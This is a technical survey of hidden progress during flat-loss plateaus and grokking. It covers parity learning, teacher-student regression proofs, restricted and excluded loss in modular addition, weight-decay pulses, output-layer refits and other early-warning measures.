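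The error reaches 49% at u ≈ 3.45 with 100 inputs per block, about 71% of the way through training, and at u ≈ 34.7 with 10,000 inputs per block, about 97% of the way through. These figures and those in the table below are calculated from the formulas of Barak and colleagues and do not appear in their paper. They agree with the paper's plateau theorem, which bounds the fraction of training left after the error reaches 49% at order (n′)^(1−k/2). For k = 3, a hundredfold increase in n′ should cut that fraction tenfold, and here it falls from 29% to 2.9%.

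| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight u | Error | Fresh examples needed to see the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% | 17,000 |
| 75% | 4 | 48.5% | 370 |
| 90% | 10 | 33.9% | 7 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.4% | 1 |

The table is for 100 inputs per block. Its last column gives the number of examples at which the average of the label times the output equals one standard error.

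The theorem requires the product of the relevant starting weights to be positive, which is true for half of all random starts. If every weight starts at +1 or −1 and the product is negative, the relevant weights shrink toward zero as 1/(1 + t) under the same equation. Zero is a critical point, and the plateau never ends in this idealized setting.

Barak and colleagues also prove that the network learns with noisy gradients at any batch size, again for half of the random starts. The proof uses learning rates so small that the accumulated noise in any weight stays below one half while the relevant weights drift upward. It guarantees learning within a number of steps of order (n′)^(2k−1), ignoring logarithms. With three blocks of 100 inputs, the bound is at least ten billion steps, although there are only a million candidate answers. The proof shows that gradual learning works, but the bound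 is too loose to explain the speed of real training.

### Is this plateau flat?

The population loss in the example, −u³, is never flat. It falls from −1 to −8 in the first half of training, while the error drops by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so computing the loss exactly would reveal the progress.

In practice, the loss is estimated from a finite batch, and the network's output is noisy. The output is the product of three sums, each typically about 10 in size, so it is usually around 1,000 in size, while its average agreement with the label is only 1. At the start, it takes about (1,000/1)², or a million, fresh examples for this agreement to equal one standard error. Halfway through, the agreement is 8 and it takes about 17,000. Detecting the same progress from accuracy takes nearly four times as many examples, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the output.

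Barak and colleagues plotted their training curves using 8,192 test examples. With that many examples, the signal in the worked example would first reach one standard error about 56% of the way through training. A larger evaluation set would therefore have detected progress earlier, without access to the weights. But the number of examples needed at the start of training grows roughly as (n′)^k, so with 10,000 inputs per block it would be about a trillion.

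In this example, the relevant weight u accelerates from the start of training, so the hidden progress is only loosely "steady", as accounts of parity learning sometimes describe it. The weight takes half of the training time to grow from 1 to 2, and the next quarter to grow from 2 to 4. Its reciprocal, 1/u, falls at a constant rate and equals the remaining training time, so in this idealized network the weight can be used to predict exactly when learning will finish.

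Whether progress is hidden evidently depends on the network as well as the task, since some real networks have no plateau. Two of the 15 settings used 100 or 1,000 neurons with the activation z^k, and their error started falling almost immediately, in a roughly straight line. It fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. The same changes did not remove the plateau from ReLU networks, and Barak and colleagues leave open why.

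### Measuring the weights during training

The most direct way to measure hidden progress is to track the weights on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues plotted these weights for sine-wave neurons and small ReLU networks, and found that the loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than every irrelevant one. The worked example suggests that exceeding each irrelevant weight may not be enough when there are many irrelevant inputs. At 49% error, the relevant weight is more than three times as large as any other in its block, but the 99 others together still usually outweigh it.

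The largest movement of any weight, ‖w_t − w_0‖_∞, can be measured without knowing which bits are relevant, unlike the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights. Early in training, the accumulated movement is an estimate of the initial population gradient, which is larger in magnitude for the relevant bits.

This measure also rises when a network trains on pure noise, because random walks spread out. If 50 weights follow independent random walks, the one that has moved furthest is typically about 2.5 times as far from its start as the standard deviation of a single walk. A steady drift has to exceed this distance to stand out, which takes about six times as many steps as it would against one walk. Since the maximum grows in both cases, learning has to be distinguished from noise by the rate of growth.

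Barak and colleagues could tell the two apart while the loss was still flat, but they did not study in detail how the measure changes over time or test how accurately it predicts when the plateau ends.

It meets their definition of a progress measure, but this shows little because any process with a memory has such a measure. If the remaining training time depends on the current state of the network, then for some number of steps s, the chance of finishing within s steps is higher in some states than in others. That chance is a function of the state, so it counts as a progress measure. One could estimate it by training copies of the network to completion and counting the steps, but that would not help as an early warning. Later experiments have tested related measures on other tasks.

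### Proofs for teacher–student regression

Later proofs show a similar separation in teacher–student regression, the continuous-output task in Kumar's simulations. A network (the student) learns to reproduce a fixed function (the teacher) that depends on only r directions in the input.

The proofs use the average gradient outer product, G = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ], to identify the student's directions, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the student's output with respect to its input. The r leading eigenvectors of G are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Comparing them with the teacher's directions gives an alignment score that doesn't depend on the size of the output. If the student's output is one-thousandth of the teacher's, its alignment is perfect. But if the teacher's mean square is 1, the student's loss is (1 − 0.001)² = 0.998, almost the same as the loss of 1 for a student that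 always outputs zero.

Small starting weights can hide progress in a two-layer ReLU network, because scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by the square of that factor. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar proves that such a network can find every teacher direction while its loss stays close to 1. With high probability, the alignment of the worst-recovered direction rises by at least 0.5 between two points on the plateau, and refitting the output layer under a fixed limit on its coefficients gives a mean squared error at least 0.399 lower at the later point. Later in the same run, the loss falls below every value on the plateau.

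That last guarantee is very weak. Kumar's formula guarantees a later drop of only about 0.00000004 in the simplest case, a single teacher direction with a cubic target. The simulations show visible drops, but their settings don't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, exact population gradients and a particular family of teachers built from cubic functions. The starting weights may have to be exponentially small, and the required width can exceed the input dimension.

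A companion theorem covers SwiGLU networks, which multiply pairs of signals together, and allows a much broader class of teachers. It guarantees that the student's most important direction aligns with the teacher's, but not that the student finds the teacher's other directions or that the loss later falls.

In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) proves a stronger separation for a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer whose step length does not depend on the size of the gradient. The student is an infinitely wide ReLU network with a small, fixed output layer. The student's leading directions match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value. The loss later falls visibly, by at least 3% of the target's variance. The theorem again assumes Gaussian inputs and exact gradients, with more than 400 input dimensions and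 at least 64 for each teacher direction.

In this theorem, the time by which the student has found the directions doesn't depend on the scale of the output layer, provided that scale is small enough, but the time given for the drop in loss is inversely proportional to it. Alignment can therefore reach its maximum early, and after that it can't be used to predict how much of the plateau remains. In the parity example, by contrast, the relevant weight keeps growing until the plateau ends.

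Kumar also trained finite networks with this version of Muon and found another kind of plateau. The loss bounced between two levels for thousands of steps because each step was too large to settle at a minimum. In some runs, the average loss stayed flat or rose while alignment improved. In simpler linear problems with the same kind of plateau, ordinary gradient descent reached zero loss, so the optimizer, not the difficulty of the task, caused the plateau there. Alignment was still rising in the second half of training in 29 of 33 configurations. In three of the configurations with many teacher directions, the worst-recovered direction was still poorly aligned at the end.

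### Proofs for other kinds of hidden progress

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studies skills that combine separately learned facts. A linear network learns a position for each object and a displacement for each relation between objects. The test uses a relation z that should equal relation x followed by relation y, on pairs of objects not included in training. The network's answer is the object closest to the predicted position, so the prediction can move steadily toward the right object while accuracy stays low. This hidden progress is on unseen questions, and the training loss need not be flat.

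The theory gives an exact condition for whether the training facts determine the combined rule. If they do, it uses the network's starting weights to predict when the skill will appear. At least 98.8% of its predictions were within 25 epochs of the observed time. For deeper networks, making the prediction requires simulating the averaged training process. If the facts don't determine the rule, more training on them doesn't help. In matched runs, networks trained further without a new fact answered at most 11% of the test questions correctly, while those given a single linking fact reached 77% to 100%.

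Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, study the plateau in grokking. They prove that a one-hidden-layer network learning modular addition can keep every training example correct, with an almost constant training loss, while its accuracy on unseen examples rises from zero to one. The proof starts from specially constructed weights and does not show that training from random weights ever reaches such a state. In their experiments, however, networks with random starting weights behaved similarly.

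## Restricted and excluded loss in modular addition

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proof about modular addition starts from specially constructed weights. Nanda and colleagues studied transformers that learned the task from random starting weights. They worked out the algorithm in a trained network, then went back through its training to see when that algorithm formed.

### The training run

The network receives two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and has to output a + b modulo 113, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

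The main run, the earlier example of grokking, trained on 30% of the possible pairs for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1, and it generalized after about 10,000 epochs. Each epoch was a single update on all the training pairs. The delay before generalization depended on the amount of data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, while those trained on 20% or less had still not generalized when training ended.

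### How the network adds

The network places the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, with w_k = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums that differ by 113 land on the same point because they are a whole number of turns apart.

A smaller example is addition modulo 5 at frequency 1, where neighboring numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn of 360°. The number at 144° is 2, which is the right answer because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

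The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, in four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w_k(a + b). If x and y are the two separate angles, the cosine is cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and a matching formula gives the sine.
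3. The output weights use these two values to give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies to get the logit.

In the example, the second step gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144°. In the third step, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

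Multiplication is the difficult part, because most operations in a network are weighted sums. Attention can multiply because how strongly a head attends to a number varies as a wave, and this strength multiplies the waves that the head copies from that number. Two of the four heads worked this way. The neurons also helped, and a formula built from waves of a single frequency and their products closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons.

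With 113 possible answers, one frequency doesn't separate them well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

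### Removing the key frequencies

A network could contain these waves without using them to produce its answers. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring the effect on the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the other frequencies were adding slightly harmful noise.

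A similar test on the neurons supported the same conclusion. The network's output depends almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer equal probability.

Four more networks, trained with different random seeds, each learned three or four key frequencies, which differed between seeds. As before, removing the key frequencies made each network perform worse than chance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran a similar test on addition modulo 31, with randomly drawn frequencies as a control, and also found that the networks relied on a small set of frequencies.

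### How the two losses work

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into progress measures by applying them at earlier points in training. For each candidate answer, a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of terms, each a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. The logits then split into

L = L_constant + L_key + L_rest.

The constant part is the same for every pair. L_key contains the 20 terms that produce the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each key frequency, and L_rest contains everything else.

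- **Restricted loss** is the loss computed from L_constant + L_key. It measures how well the network would do with only the general algorithm.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss computed from L_constant + L_rest, on the training pairs only. It measures how well the network would fit those pairs without the algorithm.

The definition of restricted loss doesn't specify whether to use training pairs or unseen ones. The choice should matter little, because so few waves provide little capacity for memorizing particular pairs. Excluded loss has to be measured on the training pairs, since memorization helps only on those. Nanda and colleagues expect a memorized solution to be spread over thousands of terms, so removing 20 of them should barely affect it. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network has come to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had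 already memorized.

### Three phases of training

The two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

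During circuit formation, the training loss is flat even though the model's computation is changing. Weight decay probably drives the change. Memorization and the general algorithm both fit the training pairs, but the general algorithm can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, and the sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm didn't form.

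Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during cleanup because until then the memorized solution interferes with the algorithm. Suppose that on some unseen pair the algorithm scores the right answer 3 higher than a wrong one, but leftover memorization adds 5 to the wrong answer's score, so the network gets the pair wrong. If weight decay shrinks that 5 to 2, the network gets the pair right, although the algorithm itself hasn't improved. On training pairs the memorized solution favors the right answer, so accuracy there stays at 100% throughout.

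Measurements of the partly trained networks support this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved before the full network's accuracy did. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which studied networks without attention, also found that idealized models built from the wave patterns in the networks' weights reached substantial accuracy when the networks themselves had not generalized at all.

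The restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, and its curve bends when the jump begins, so the network is strengthening the algorithm as well as removing the memorized solution. A replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, shows this overlap in the embeddings. Its network ended up with four main frequencies, and accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90% at epoch 10,017. At one frequency, the numbers formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100, so part of the algorithm was in place long before generalization. The circles at the other three became clean at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300, the last of them after the jump.

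The phases can unfold differently in other networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23. The loss on unseen pairs fell sharply while the weights were still growing overall. Weight decay dominated only afterwards, though it was already pruning the weaker frequencies in each neuron during the sharp fall.

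### Why composition might make learning abrupt

Nanda and colleagues suggest that abrupt learning is natural for any skill that combines several steps, because each step helps only when the others are present. The gradients start small and grow as the steps improve, as in the earlier example where the benefit is the product of two strengths.

This does not explain how the first step starts. A component might initially be useful for something else, as a light-sensitive membrane was useful before eyes had lenses. The weights might also drift randomly until they happen to form a rough version of the skill. Nanda and colleagues favor a third explanation, that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of many circuits and training strengthens the useful ones, but they suspect that all three processes contribute.

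They have some evidence for this preference. In one task, a two-layer transformer predicted tokens in random sequences that each contained one repeated stretch. Information about the previous token doesn't help predict the next one in this task unless another component uses it to find the repetition. The transformer still learned the task, and learned it abruptly, so the usefulness of components on their own cannot be the full explanation. The gradual changes in restricted and excluded loss are evidence against pure wandering.

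The modular addition experiment tests the main hypothesis only indirectly. Restricted loss measures the output of the whole algorithm, so it cannot show that one step had to form before another could. Nanda and colleagues did not track the gradients of the separate steps or test whether supplying one step ready-made helped the others form sooner. They also saw sharp drops in the loss on other small tasks, including five-digit addition, but these drops could have other causes.

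He and colleagues provide more direct support with equations for the early training of a two-layer network. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the strength of the wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Once the two waves are aligned,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ and dβ/dt ≈ pα²,

where p is the modulus. Doubling both strengths makes both grow four times as fast, much like the accelerating weights in the parity example. The dependence is not fully mutual, though. The input wave cannot grow without an output wave, but the output wave can start growing from the input wave alone.

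These equations assume very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. They also assume training on every possible pair, so there is no grokking. At this stage the frequencies don't affect one another, so the reinforcement is between layers and each frequency can develop at its own rate.

### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to these measures is that they depend on the finished network. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to that network's output weights and keeping the frequencies that stood out. The restricted loss at epoch 2,000 therefore uses information from epoch 40,000, and nobody could have computed it during the run.

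In 575-lab's replication, the final frequencies would have been hard to guess early. At epoch 1,000, three of the four final frequencies each accounted for 2.2% to 2.8% of the variation in the number embeddings. An even split among the 56 possible frequencies would give each 1.8%. Of the frequencies that later disappeared, one had reached 2.8% by epoch 9,000 and another had 7% at epoch 12,000.

Rerunning the same configuration wouldn't have settled the matter either. An earlier run with the same settings, random seed and training pairs ended up with five frequencies instead of four, which 575-lab attributes to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor. He et al. prove that the starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron, but only under simplifying assumptions.

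Choosing the key frequencies in hindsight is a serious problem for forecasting, but it does much less to weaken the claim that progress was hidden. An ablation at epoch 5,000 measures what those frequencies contribute to the network at that epoch, however the researchers chose them. If those frequencies alone give better answers on unseen pairs than the full network does, the network already contains a useful part of the general solution.

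Nanda and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need the finished network. It computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the highest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals. This version can be used without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but it still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

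That knowledge may not transfer even to a closely related task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a restricted loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for modular addition but 0.71 for modular subtraction, where the network also relied on frequencies outside the key set. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't depend on the task's algebra but are less directly connected to the learned algorithm.

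Even when a measure avoids hindsight, changing before the jump is weak evidence that it gives a useful warning. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) points out that memorization also precedes grokking in every run. Nanda and colleagues' five runs with different seeds all finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each, so the end of memorization did not predict when they would happen.

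## How early these measures move in other grokking experiments

Nanda and colleagues described the timing of restricted and excluded loss mostly from one run. Several 2026 experiments timed these and other measures in more runs and on other tasks. The measures' lead times ranged from about 50 to several thousand training steps, and in some cases a measure changed only after the network had generalized.

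### Restricted loss in 29 runs

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 with 30 random seeds. All 30 models fitted the training pairs within 250 steps, and 29 later generalized, first reaching 95% accuracy on unseen pairs between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This spread makes it possible to distinguish a measure that tracks grokking from one that only changes with training time.

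To find when each measure moved, Mehendale and Chopra saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and examined the 3,000 steps on either side of the 95% mark. The midpoint of the restricted loss is the first checkpoint at which it falls below the average of its value at the start of this window and its final value. If the loss starts at 2.1 and ends at 0.1, the midpoint is the first checkpoint with a loss below 1.1. The excluded loss rises, so its midpoint is the first checkpoint above the halfway value. On average, the restricted loss reached its midpoint 1,966 steps before the 95% mark (standard deviation 647 steps), and the excluded loss reached its midpoint 1,026 steps before it (standard deviation 646 steps).

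The restricted loss clearly tracks grokking, since its lead varied far less than the arrival times, which had a standard deviation of 4,116 steps. But much of the lead exists only because 95% accuracy comes near the end of the jump. Accuracy on unseen pairs already averaged 16% at the start of the window, compared with 1% for guessing. It averaged 26% when the restricted loss averaged 1.37, and 58% when the restricted loss averaged 0.64. By the time the restricted loss was halfway down, ordinary test accuracy was already visibly rising.

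The window also misses the start of the decline, because the restricted loss already averages 2.09 when it opens, less than half the 4.6 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Some of that early drop may come from memorization. The original measure, from Nanda and colleagues, kept waves in the two input numbers, which leave little room for memorized answers. Mehendale and Chopra instead keep waves in the candidate answer, separately for each training pair. A memorized answer is a spike at one candidate, and a spike contains a little of every wave, so their restricted loss can drop below 4.6 before the network has any general algorithm.

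These timings also cover only the runs that generalized, so they give no false-alarm rate.

### A task with almost no early signal

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found a task where restricted loss gives almost no early warning of grokking. The network must decide whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. It trains on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. On a grid of all the pairs, the correct answers form a checkerboard, so Lin and Wang computed the restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard pattern and a constant in the network's outputs.

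The restricted loss on unseen pairs began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on those pairs did. Two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues gave no warning either. The distance of the weights from their starting values leveled off early in training. The checkerboard's share of the Fourier energy in the last hidden layer stayed near zero throughout the plateau and rose only as the network generalized. The measures were late even though the rule was known from the beginning.

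This comparison used only four runs, and Lin and Wang had screened the runs heavily. They trained 1,000 networks and kept the 177 that ended with at least 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. Of those, they kept the 105 that took at least 5,000 epochs between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and fewer than 1,000 epochs to go from 55% to 75% test accuracy. Their main analysis used the first 30 by seed. These rules favor long plateaus with sharp endings, so they probably removed many runs that would have shown gradual progress. The result is good evidence that these measures can show almost no progress during a plateau, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

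### Testing the plateau with weight-decay pulses

In their main experiment, Lin and Wang look for hidden change in another way, by restarting training from a saved state and slightly raising or lowering weight decay for 500 epochs. They then return weight decay to its normal setting and record how much earlier or later the network generalizes. The saved state includes the optimizer's running averages and the random-number generator, so the restarted runs differ only in the temporary change to weight decay.

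They took a starting point every 25 epochs along the plateau and tried ten pulses from each, changing the weight decay by up to 0.25 (5%) in either direction from a baseline of 5. One example run needed 331 starting points and therefore 3,310 additional training runs.

Early in the plateau, the size and direction of a weight decay pulse had no consistent relation to its effect on when the network generalized. In the example run, a consistent relation appeared between about epochs 5,000 and 5,500. From then on, larger increases in weight decay brought generalization forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. Test accuracy was still at chance and would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs. The overall size of the weights cannot easily explain the change, since it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau.

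Lin and Wang also tested whether the pulses changed which solution the network found. They took the pulsed and unpulsed networks when each first reached 95% accuracy, and measured the test loss at points on a straight line between their weights. A large rise in loss along this line, called a high barrier, suggests that the two networks found different solutions. Early pulses often produced high barriers, but the barriers shrank toward zero for later pulses. Late pulses therefore seem to affect when the network finds a solution more than which solution it finds.

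The same ordering appeared in 24 sparse parity runs selected from 508 and in 16 unscreened modular addition runs. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the effects became ordered, so the two changes don't have to happen together.

The pulses cannot serve as an early warning, because the effect of a pulse is unknown until the pulsed network has generalized. Learning at epoch 5,000 that the effects are ordered would require training ten copies to the end. But the experiment is more convincing evidence about the plateau than the other measures on this task, because it showed a change in the network's response to training while its outputs still looked uninformative.

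### Refitting the output layer

A network's hidden layers may contain useful features before its own output layer can use them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan test for this by freezing the hidden layers at a checkpoint and fitting a new output layer on the training pairs alone. They fit it with ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. They measure its accuracy on unseen pairs and then discard it, so it never affects training. This train-only refit doesn't require the finished network or the knowledge that the solution consists of waves.

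In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's main experiment, 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons learned addition modulo 31 from 768 of the 961 pairs. They used development runs to choose a window from update 4,500 to 12,000 and fixed it before starting these 20. Within the window, the networks got every training pair right, and the training loss varied by 6.3% to 7.8%, depending on the run. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The refit, which they checked every 500 updates, first reached 90% at update 6,500 in every run. The networks reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later.

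The training loss stayed near 1.5 even though the networks got every training answer right, because they were not confident. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the correct answer, which is still the top choice if each of the other 30 answers has a lower probability. In the usual grokking setup, the training loss is almost zero by this stage.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested a stricter claim on addition modulo 23. They specified in advance that accuracy on unseen pairs should reach 90% while the training loss never fell more than 0.5% below its earlier peak in the window. They required 18 of 20 runs to pass, but only 10 did. All 20 new runs passed a second test, which lowered the accuracy target to 50%.

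They also tracked the Fourier fraction, which measures how much of the hidden layer's activity depends only on the sum of the two inputs. For each neuron, the calculation subtracts the mean activation over all possible input pairs, then averages the results over pairs with the same sum. The Fourier fraction is the share of the total squared variation that remains after this averaging. It equals 1 if every neuron depends only on the sum, and would be about 0.03 for a random pattern with this modulus.

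Over the window, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, mostly because other activity shrank. Total variation fell to about a fifth of its initial value, while the part that depends only on the sum grew by less than a third. This resembles the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described, although here the network's own accuracy was still near zero for much of that time.

#### The optimizer

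The training method helps to produce the flat loss. The gradient of the hidden weights is a matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into separate directions with different strengths:

F = UΣZᵀ.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replace all the nonzero strengths in Σ with the same value and scale the update to a fixed length, giving UZᵀ/√r, where r is the number of nonzero strengths. With strengths of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would move the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while this optimizer moves them equally far along both. The output layer's update keeps the direction of its ordinary gradient but also has a fixed length.

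As with the simplified Muon in Kumar's earlier proof, a small gradient therefore doesn't slow the weights down. When the researchers trained networks with three to five hidden layers using a normalized version of the ordinary gradient, the networks still generalized, but the training loss kept falling while they did. The fixed step length alone is evidently not enough to keep the loss flat.

#### What the two theorems add

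Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proof from constructed starting weights consists of two theorems, which describe different ways for progress to stay hidden.

The first construction applies to primes p of at least 101, with training pairs (a, b) for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. These are just under half of all pairs. The training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, its value when every answer has equal probability, while accuracy on unseen pairs goes from zero to one and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. One group of neurons pushes toward the right answer from the start. Another group is active only on unseen pairs and pushes toward wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the second group without changing the outputs on training pairs, and accuracy jumps when the already present first group outweighs it.

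The second theorem allows a random split, in which each pair has an 80% chance of being in the training set. For large enough primes and most splits, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The refit is accurate on nearly all unseen pairs from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the last update of the window. The hidden layer can already represent every function of the two inputs at the start, so the refit improves because the fitting procedure picks a better function. The construction needs p²(p − 1)² neurons, or about 100 million for p = 101. It proves that a refit can be accurate early, but gives little indication of how early this will happen in practice.

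#### Transformers reverse the order

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 113. In all ten runs, the ordinary refit reached 50% accuracy later than the network did, by a median of 1,200 updates. Ridge regression weighted all 56 frequencies of the answer equally, but the transformer's final activations contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point.

A refit that kept only the eight strongest frequencies in the training data improved before the network did in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. This version depends on the fact that the solution consists of waves, but it doesn't use the finished network. A refit that uses no knowledge of the task can therefore miss progress if it doesn't suit how the network stores its answers.

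### General-purpose measures

*Two Speeds of Learning* looks for hidden progress in how well a network's last-layer activations separate the possible answers. It projects the activations onto random subspaces of different sizes. Its main measure, the critical dimension, is the smallest size at which flat boundaries can still separate the answers at least half the time. A lower value means the answers are easier to tell apart.

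In modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations, roughly 5% to 50% of the fall in critical dimension on unseen examples, and 20% to 80% on training examples, came before test accuracy started to improve, depending on the task and network. These shares include the fall that happened while the network was still fitting its training data, so not all of this progress happened on the plateau. They also don't show how many steps of warning the measure would give.

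In one of the paper's examples, a network was trained to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, with starting weights more than four times their normal size. During the plateau before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and the accuracy of a linear probe fell, both signs that the features were getting worse. The delay disappeared with normal starting weights and the full training set. A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the network was improving all along.

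#### Effective rank moves late

Another general-purpose measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's normalized singular values, so a matrix with ten equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of 10. Low rank looks more like a consequence of grokking than a cause. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of one layer fell fastest about 900 steps after the 95% mark. Forcing that layer's matrix to have low rank from the start did not make the average network generalize sooner than a suitable control, and forcing low rank on the number embeddings prevented 15 of 20 runs from generalizing.

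Truong (2026) found in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the effective rank of the embeddings can keep falling for more than 10,000 steps after generalization. Two networks trained with different limits on their weights had similar effective ranks when they grokked, about 46 and 48. The first stayed near 42, while the second eventually fell to about 12, a difference that comparing them at grokking would have missed.

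The timing also depends on the architecture. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the network's activations, reduced the share of the compression completed by the time of grokking from 87% to 25%. This share is more informative than Truong's lag figures, because the procedure searches for the end of compression only after the jump and therefore cannot detect a negative lag. Truong also cites Sivasankar's measure of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronized, which led grokking by about 1,700 steps on average. The order of events evidently depends on which property of the network is measured.

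#### Early signals with false alarms

Mehendale and Chopra tested how close each coordinate of the number embeddings was to a single wave. This test requires knowing that waves matter, but not which frequencies the network will use. They averaged the measure over the first 2,500 steps and set off an alarm when it rose three standard deviations above that average. The alarm came before the 95% mark in all 14 successful runs they tested, by a median of 7,625 steps. It also went off in all seven runs that never generalized.

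Extending the baseline period to 5,000 steps cut the median lead to 5,250 steps and removed none of the false alarms. This is a much longer lead than restricted loss had in the same kind of network, but the signal cannot be used to predict which runs will succeed.

### Computing the solution before training

The strongest reply to the complaint about hindsight is *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), which computes before training where the network should end up. Its main task is composing permutations of five objects. The network has a vector for each of the 120 permutations. Taking the same coordinate from every vector gives a list of 120 numbers, or a point in a 120-dimensional space.

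Jeong and colleagues use representation theory, a generalization of Fourier analysis, to divide this space into blocks. A suitable set of blocks must distinguish all the permutations from one another, and the network needs access to each whole block. For this task, the smallest suitable sets span 16 dimensions, and there are two of them. The calculation requires only the task's multiplication table, which lists the result of every composition.

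Confining the network's embeddings to one of these subspaces reduced the median time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150. Projecting them onto it once, before training, was enough for the network to grok within 270 steps. The researchers also varied how much of the starting embedding lay in the subspace. If α is that share, the number of steps to grokking followed

τ = t₀ + Cα⁻ᵖ,

where t₀, C and p are fitted constants. They had listed this formula and four alternatives in advance. Fitted only to runs with altered starting points, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, within 1.4% of the true value.

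The formula is less informative about single runs. With ordinary random starts, about 13% of the embedding lies in the subspace, yet the time to grokking ranged from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. Measuring the share again during training might help, because Jeong and colleagues report that in ordinary runs the embeddings move toward the subspace long before test accuracy rises.

They also calculate the highest accuracy a network can reach without a suitable subspace. For example, one block encodes only whether a permutation is even or odd. A network confined to that block cannot distinguish among the 60 permutations of each kind, so its accuracy over all pairs is at most 1 in 60, however long it trains.

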